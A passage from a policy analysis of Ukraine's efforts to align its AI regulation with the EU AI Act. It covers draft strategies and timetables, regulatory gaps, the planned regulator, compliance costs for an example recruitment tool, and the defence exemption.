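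On that timetable, the AI bill would have to name an authority that does not yet exist, give the work to NCEC as it stands, or leave the choice of authority open. NCEC is a debatable choice because the EU cares about security in this field. In its 2025 report, the European Commission criticised NCEC for licensing a high-risk supplier in a 5G pilot in Lviv, which went against the spirit of an agreement that Ukrainian authorities had signed.

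### The draft strategy to 2030

The operational plan accompanies a national AI strategy to 2030. Ukraine told the Commission it would adopt the strategy by the end of 2025, but both documents were still drafts in spring 2026, and there is no sign that the government has adopted the strategy since.

Regulation is only part of the strategy. The first goal in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's text includes large-scale use of AI by companies and turning Ukraine's digital state into an "agentic state" that automates its functions. Governance comes under the fourth goal, which calls for deployment that is both "rapid" and "responsible". The ministry's public ambitions also emphasise deployment. The Judicial and Legal Newspaper reported in June that Ukraine wants to use AI throughout its government bodies by 2030 and be among the world's top three.

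The ministry that promotes AI is also preparing the bill to regulate it. Because the state plans to automate its services, it will be a major deployer of systems that the AI Act may class as high-risk. The strategy therefore gives the government reason to want rules that are both workable and light.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation gives each measure in the draft operational plan a completion date and an indicator of success. Besides the two bills, the spring draft includes adopting at least ten harmonised standards by December 2027. Technical standards set out practical steps for testing a system or documenting its data. Ukraine does not fully control that deadline because the standards depend on work in the EU, where late standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus.

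### Why the target dates differ

The expected dates for the AI law have changed a lot since 2023. Officials first expected a draft in 2024, and a later target was legislation by 2030. The dates set in 2026 are much closer, but they refer to different steps.

| Target | What should exist by then |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A first draft |
| 2030 | Legislation |
| During 2026 (Mintsyfra, June 2026) | A law drafted by the working group |
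| December 2026 (draft operational plan) | A bill submitted to the Cabinet |
| December 2028 (adaptation programme) | A law, with an institution able to apply it |

The three dates from 2026 are compatible. A bill could reach the Cabinet in December 2026, spend a year or more in government and parliament, and take effect once a regulator is ready in 2028. The different years therefore don't necessarily mean that the government brought the law forward and then postponed it within a few months.

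Only the December 2028 date has a documented explanation, which is the time needed to build an institution. The reasons for the earlier changes have to be inferred. The 2024 draft was probably set aside because the ministry decided to begin with voluntary tools, and 2030 may have been the end of a planning period.

The accession talks may have contributed little to the return to an earlier date, since drafting in 2026 is roughly what the White Paper's own timetable implied. Still, the working group met three months after the benchmarks arrived, and the ministry describes the law as a way to synchronise Ukraine with EU rules. The talks more clearly limit the government's freedom to change its mind, because a future minister who prefers to stay with voluntary codes would now have to explain that choice to the Commission and 27 member states.

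### Advice, a seat without a vote, and money

The EU also helps Ukraine prepare. Most of this help makes alignment easier without obliging Ukraine to legislate, and some forms of it are considerably more valuable than others.

Expert advice affects the law most directly. In July 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation began a partnership under the EU4Digital Facility, an EU-funded programme for the Union's eastern neighbours, to align Ukraine's approach with the AI Act. Workshops began on 7 October, and the first stage had more than 150 participants, according to the ministry's *AI regulation* (2025). Attendance shows interest but is little evidence of how much drafting skill the ministry gained. Officials were still working with the Commission on the legislation in June 2026.

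Ukraine also has observer status on the European AI Board, where representatives of the member states advise the Commission and coordinate how they apply the Act. It first took part on 24 October 2025. As an observer, Ukraine can learn early how national authorities interpret the Act and where they struggle to apply it, but it has no vote on interpretations that it will later have to follow.

Money comes mainly through programmes in which Ukrainian organisations compete for grants. Under an agreement signed in 2022, Ukraine joined the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the practical use of digital technology. The programme also co-finances European Digital Innovation Hubs, where small firms and public bodies can try out technology and get training before they invest. In its 2025 report, the Commission counted 225 Ukrainian institutions taking part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research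 programme, across all fields. Neither Digital Europe nor Horizon Europe provides a budget for a regulator.

Ukraine has also sought to join EuroHPC, the joint venture through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Membership would give Ukrainian researchers and companies better access to computing power in return for a national contribution. The "AI Factory" that the Ukrainian government announced in August 2025, together with plans for a national language model, is state infrastructure and separate from EuroHPC, which uses the same name for its own AI centres.

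The incentive to align can be much stronger when alignment brings a benefit before membership, as it did in telecoms. Ukraine met all the EU's requirements on roaming and joined the "Roam Like at Home" area on 1 January 2026, so Ukrainians can use their phones in the EU without roaming charges. Kachka named telecoms and digital markets, but not AI, as fields where Ukraine could integrate fully before accession.

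## Where Ukraine's rules fall short of the AI Act

Ukraine has a regulatory sandbox, a code of conduct and extensive guidance, but almost none of the AI Act's duties are legally binding there. In *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, Muzychenko, Petryk and Sachenko (2025) compared the Ukrainian and EU systems and found that as of early 2026 Ukraine had no risk classes for AI, no mandatory certification and no independent oversight. Ukraine had not filled these gaps by mid-2026.

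Most of the planned measures in the table come from the draft operational plan for Ukraine's national AI strategy, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту*.

| Area | AI Act | Ukraine in mid-2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Bans in force since February 2025 | No bans specific to AI | AI bill |
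| High-risk requirements | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | No high-risk category; voluntary code and HUDERIA assessment | AI bill; online HUDERIA form by December 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | Required before sale or use | None; a sandbox audit has no legal effect | At least ten harmonised standards by December 2027 |
| Transparency | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; marking of generated content | A promise by the code's signatories | AI bill; web page on algorithms in public services by December 2027 |
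| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Nothing specific | Nothing specific outside the AI bill |
| Supervision and fines | Independent authorities; fines of up to 7% of turnover | No AI authority and no AI fines | Bill on a Unified Digital Regulator by June 2027 |
| Sandbox | At least one in each member state by August 2027 | Running since June 2025 | Permanent legal basis and 200 tested projects by June 2028 |
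| Remedies | Complaint to the authority; explanation of some decisions | Courts; complaint to the ombudsman about personal data | AI bill; new data protection law |

### How far general law fills the gaps

*AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, by the law firm CMS, lists five general laws that bear on AI, covering personal data, cybersecurity, cloud services, copyright and information. The 2010 data protection law goes furthest, but it regulates how organisations handle data, not which AI practices are acceptable. For example, an employer in Kyiv who installed software to infer employees' emotions would need a legal ground for processing their data, whereas the same employer in the EU would be violating an AI Act ban.

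The ministry's guidance may also lead companies to misjudge their risk category under the AI Act. In April 2026 it published recommendations on AI assistants and agents that, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, advise organisations to judge a system by its autonomy. The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, even if the software has little autonomy and a manager makes every decision.

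Conformity assessment is a gap, but Ukraine could introduce most of the procedure without a network of certification bodies. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves. The Act calls for an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in regulated products. Ukraine would still need requirements for providers to assess their systems against and an authority able to check their documentation.

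Ukraine has no rules for general-purpose models. The draft plan promises at least one competitive language model for Ukrainian by the end of 2026. If the developer offered that model on the EU market, even under an open licence, it would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content under the AI Act, neither of which Ukrainian law requires.

Of Ukraine's measures, the sandbox comes closest to its EU counterpart. But a company in an EU sandbox that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, and it can use the final report as evidence in its conformity assessment. Ukraine has no such fines or assessments, so its sandbox can offer only advice. The EU also lets developers reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain public-interest projects. *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility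 for Use* (Petriv and Spesyvtseva, 2025) lists the conditions, which include a separate processing environment, deletion of the data afterwards and a published summary of the project.

The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, considers data protection the main obstacle to a working AI law. In a 2026 study, it warned that such a law could remain "fragmentary and declarative" because Ukraine has only partly adopted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act was written to work alongside the GDPR and does not repeat its rules on consent, profiling or sensitive data. A Ukrainian copy of the Act would therefore depend on rules that Ukraine lacks. Bill No. 8153, which dates from October 2022, would supply them, but parliament has approved it only in principle.

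The Research Service recommends reforming data protection before passing the AI law, or at least alongside it, and then adapting the rules for fields such as health care and justice. Working on both laws in parallel is safer, because in a strict sequence a stalled data protection bill would also delay the AI law.

### The planned regulator against the Act's demands

The draft plan would make the Unified Digital Regulator the market surveillance authority for AI, but officials were still considering this in June 2026. The Act requires such an authority to be independent and to have enough expert staff and the power to investigate.

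The regulator's independence will be hard to prove because the state is itself a keen user of AI. The ministry wants an AI agent to provide at least 20 services on Diia, the government's online portal, by the end of 2027. It also wants at least ten central government bodies to pilot an AI assistant for civil servants by the end of 2026. If any of these systems helped to decide who receives benefits, the regulator might have to investigate the ministry that drafted its founding law. The regulator's freedom to do so would depend on who appoints and dismisses its head and who sets its budget.

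Staffing is the weakest point. The Act requires authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The government wants to build its AI oversight on the telecoms regulator NCEC, which received about UAH 200 million in the 2025 state budget and sought UAH 500 million for 2026, according to dev.ua. Britain set aside £10 million just to prepare its existing regulators for AI, more than twice NCEC's 2025 budget. Ukraine's draft plan would train 500 senior civil servants a year to manage AI projects, but not to inspect them.

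Parliament could quickly grant the legal powers, including access to documentation, training data and, in some cases, source code, and the right to order a system off the market. But a single regulator could not hold them all, because the Act assigns market surveillance of AI in law enforcement, migration and justice to the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Financial supervisors would also normally oversee banks' credit scoring.

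Because the parliamentary ombudsman supervises data protection in Ukraine, the Research Service recommends one coordinating centre for AI, with separate data protection supervision and powers for sector regulators. Its survey of EU countries includes an encouraging precedent for NCEC. Lithuania gave market surveillance to its communications regulator and made its Innovation Agency the notifying authority. The Ukrainian draft plan assigns market surveillance but does not mention a notifying authority.

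### One recruitment tool in two markets

Suppose a firm in Kyiv sells software that reads CVs, scores applicants and gives recruiters a shortlist. It has one customer in Ukraine and another in Germany.

| Period | Duties in Ukraine | Duties in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Data protection law; any voluntary promises | The Act's bans, AI literacy and transparency rules; the GDPR |
| From 2 December 2027 | The same, unless parliament acts early | High-risk duties as well |
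| After a Ukrainian law modelled on the Act | The same high-risk duties, under a Ukrainian authority | No change before accession |

Today the firm may not sell its German customer a feature that infers job applicants' emotions from video interviews. If the product includes a chatbot, applicants must be told that they are talking to a machine. The firm must also take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the employer, while the firm processes the data on the employer's instructions.

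In Ukraine, the firm and its customer need a legal ground for using the data. Applicants have a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences, but it is debatable whether rejecting a CV has such consequences, since nobody is legally entitled to the job. The GDPR avoids this problem by also covering decisions that affect a person in a similarly significant way.

From December 2027, the firm will have to do the following for its German customer:

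- manage risks throughout the system's life and run a quality management system;
- examine the training data for bias and test the system's accuracy and security;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system for logging and human oversight;
- carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE mark;
- appoint a representative in the EU and register the system in the EU database;
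- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

The exception for narrow procedural tasks will not apply, because the software profiles people. The German employer will have duties of its own, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system and telling applicants that it is in use. Few software companies could rely for long on the exemption for systems already on the market, because it ends when a system's design changes significantly.

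On the same day, nothing would change for the Ukrainian customer. The firm could legally sell a tested and documented version in Germany and an untested one at home, at least until Ukraine has its own law, which the government expects in December 2028. If that law copied the Act in full, the firm could reuse most of its technical work, but it would probably have to register the system twice and report incidents to two authorities. Accession would end this duplication and the need for an EU representative.

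### Whether a Ukrainian law would open the EU market

The EU does not exclude AI providers from countries without an AI law. A Kyiv firm can already sell its product in Germany if the product complies with the AI Act, whatever Ukrainian law requires. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine presents matching legislation as a way to give Ukrainian AI products access to foreign markets, which is wrong if taken literally.

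A Ukrainian certificate would not count in the EU either. Article 39 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 39 Conformity assessment bodies of third countries* (2024), lets certification bodies outside the EU do the work of the EU's notified bodies only if their country has concluded an agreement with the EU. The bodies must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The article is still in the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 39*.

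A Ukrainian law could help with the second condition but cannot replace the agreement. Without the agreement, even if a Ukrainian laboratory certified a facial recognition system under rules identical to the EU's, the developer would still need an EU body wherever the Act requires outside assessment. EU countries supervise their own certification bodies and can withdraw their status, but they have no such control over a laboratory in Kyiv. The CV-screening firm avoids the problem because it can assess its own product. The ministry's proposed label would not help either company because it is not a certificate.

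A matching law would still help exporters, who could design one product for both markets and spread the cost of documentation over more customers. Ukrainian lawyers, testers and officials would gain experience with the same rules, and foreign partners would have less to check. But the ministry also cites the "Brussels effect", the tendency of international companies to follow EU rules everywhere because separate versions cost more. If the ministry is right, exporters have reason to follow the Act at home even without a Ukrainian law.

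### What compliance might cost

In the best available estimate, Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Ukrainian think tank, calculates that complying with the Act could cost business tens of millions of euros over three to five years if 10–15% of Ukrainian AI companies develop high-risk systems. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) reports the estimate and puts the sector at more than 240 companies and the market at nearly $420 million in 2025.

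On those figures, 24 to 36 companies would be building high-risk systems. If they bore the whole cost, even €20 million, the low end of "tens of millions", would mean €550,000 to €830,000 each. A large exporter could afford that, but it could put a startup out of business. Yukhymenko expects most other companies to face mainly organisational and legal work, "less about money and more about discipline and time".

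The 10–15% share is assumed rather than based on a count of products, and the total depends heavily on it. The estimate also covers all AI Act compliance, including costs that exporters will face whatever Ukraine does. A Ukrainian law would add less than this, though the extra cost would fall on firms with only domestic customers. The estimate excludes the cost of the regulator and dates from January 2026, before the Digital Omnibus became law.

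### The defence exemption and dual-use systems

The ministry does not intend to regulate AI in defence. It argues in the White Paper that restrictions adopted by Ukraine alone would put the country at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not adopt them. In its view, only an international convention with effective oversight could work. Kozhukhar and Petrenko describe this position as consistent with the AI Act, which is correct as far as weapons are concerned.

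The White Paper, however, exempts a sector, while Article 2(3) of the Act exempts systems only when they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. If the defence ministry used the Kyiv firm's software to hire civilian office staff, a sectoral exemption would cover it. To be exempt under the Act, the ministry would have to argue that this hiring served an exclusively military, defence or national security purpose.

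Dual-use systems, which have both military and civilian uses, are harder to classify. As Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain, a military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public safety purposes, and whoever does so must make sure it complies. Facial recognition software is exempt when soldiers use it to identify enemy troops, but covered when police use it to find a burglar. In wartime, many cases are less clear. For example, a patrol looking for saboteurs may be protecting national security and investigating a crime at the same time.

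Documentation is another difficulty. A developer who trained a system on battlefield data would have to describe that data before selling a high-risk civilian version, and some of it may be secret. More companies will face this problem if the government's draft plan succeeds, because it calls for easier export licensing by December 2028 so that firms can sell defence technology on civilian and allied markets. For military use, the plan proposes only guidance and training on ethics, by December 2027.

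### How fast to align

At a meeting in April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine not to leave AI unregulated until accession, because it would need an experienced supervisor by the time the Act applied there directly. Petriv and Spesyvtseva, lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, also want binding rules, above all on who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. The best argument against delay is that recruiting and training a regulator takes years, whatever is in the final text.

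Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on immersive technology and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, objects that the EU wrote the Act for peacetime. The news site Status reported his argument in August 2026. He wants a Ukrainian law that draws on the country's experience with drone guidance and air defence and favours technology that makes defence cheaper than attack. His example is an AI-guided interceptor that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a million-dollar missile.

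Supporters of the Act can reply that it would not apply to the interceptor, and that war is no reason to leave recruitment software untested. Kostenko's case is stronger for dual-use systems, because the Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, which could bring wartime tools under civilian rules. He also wants the law to set clear limits on the state's use of AI and guarantee citizens' rights, so he is not simply arguing for deregulation.

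Yukhymenko accepts that alignment is inevitable but sees the EU's postponement as a chance to proceed without haste. He argues that introducing strict rules too early could stifle a growing industry, while ignoring EU standards would deprive it of a major market. Part of his argument is weaker than it was in January, because the EU has now fixed its new dates. More amendments may follow. Viktoriia Podhorna told the parliamentary committee that an expert who had worked on the Act expected it to need revision every two years. If so, waiting for a final text would delay alignment indefinitely.

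Supporters of waiting can reply that Ukraine could pass a law early and still delay its costliest parts. According to the White Paper, the EU set no deadlines in 2024 for individual provisions to take effect. The government's target of December 2028 is a year after the first high-risk duties begin in the EU, which would give Ukrainian officials time to see which requirements cause trouble before enforcing them.
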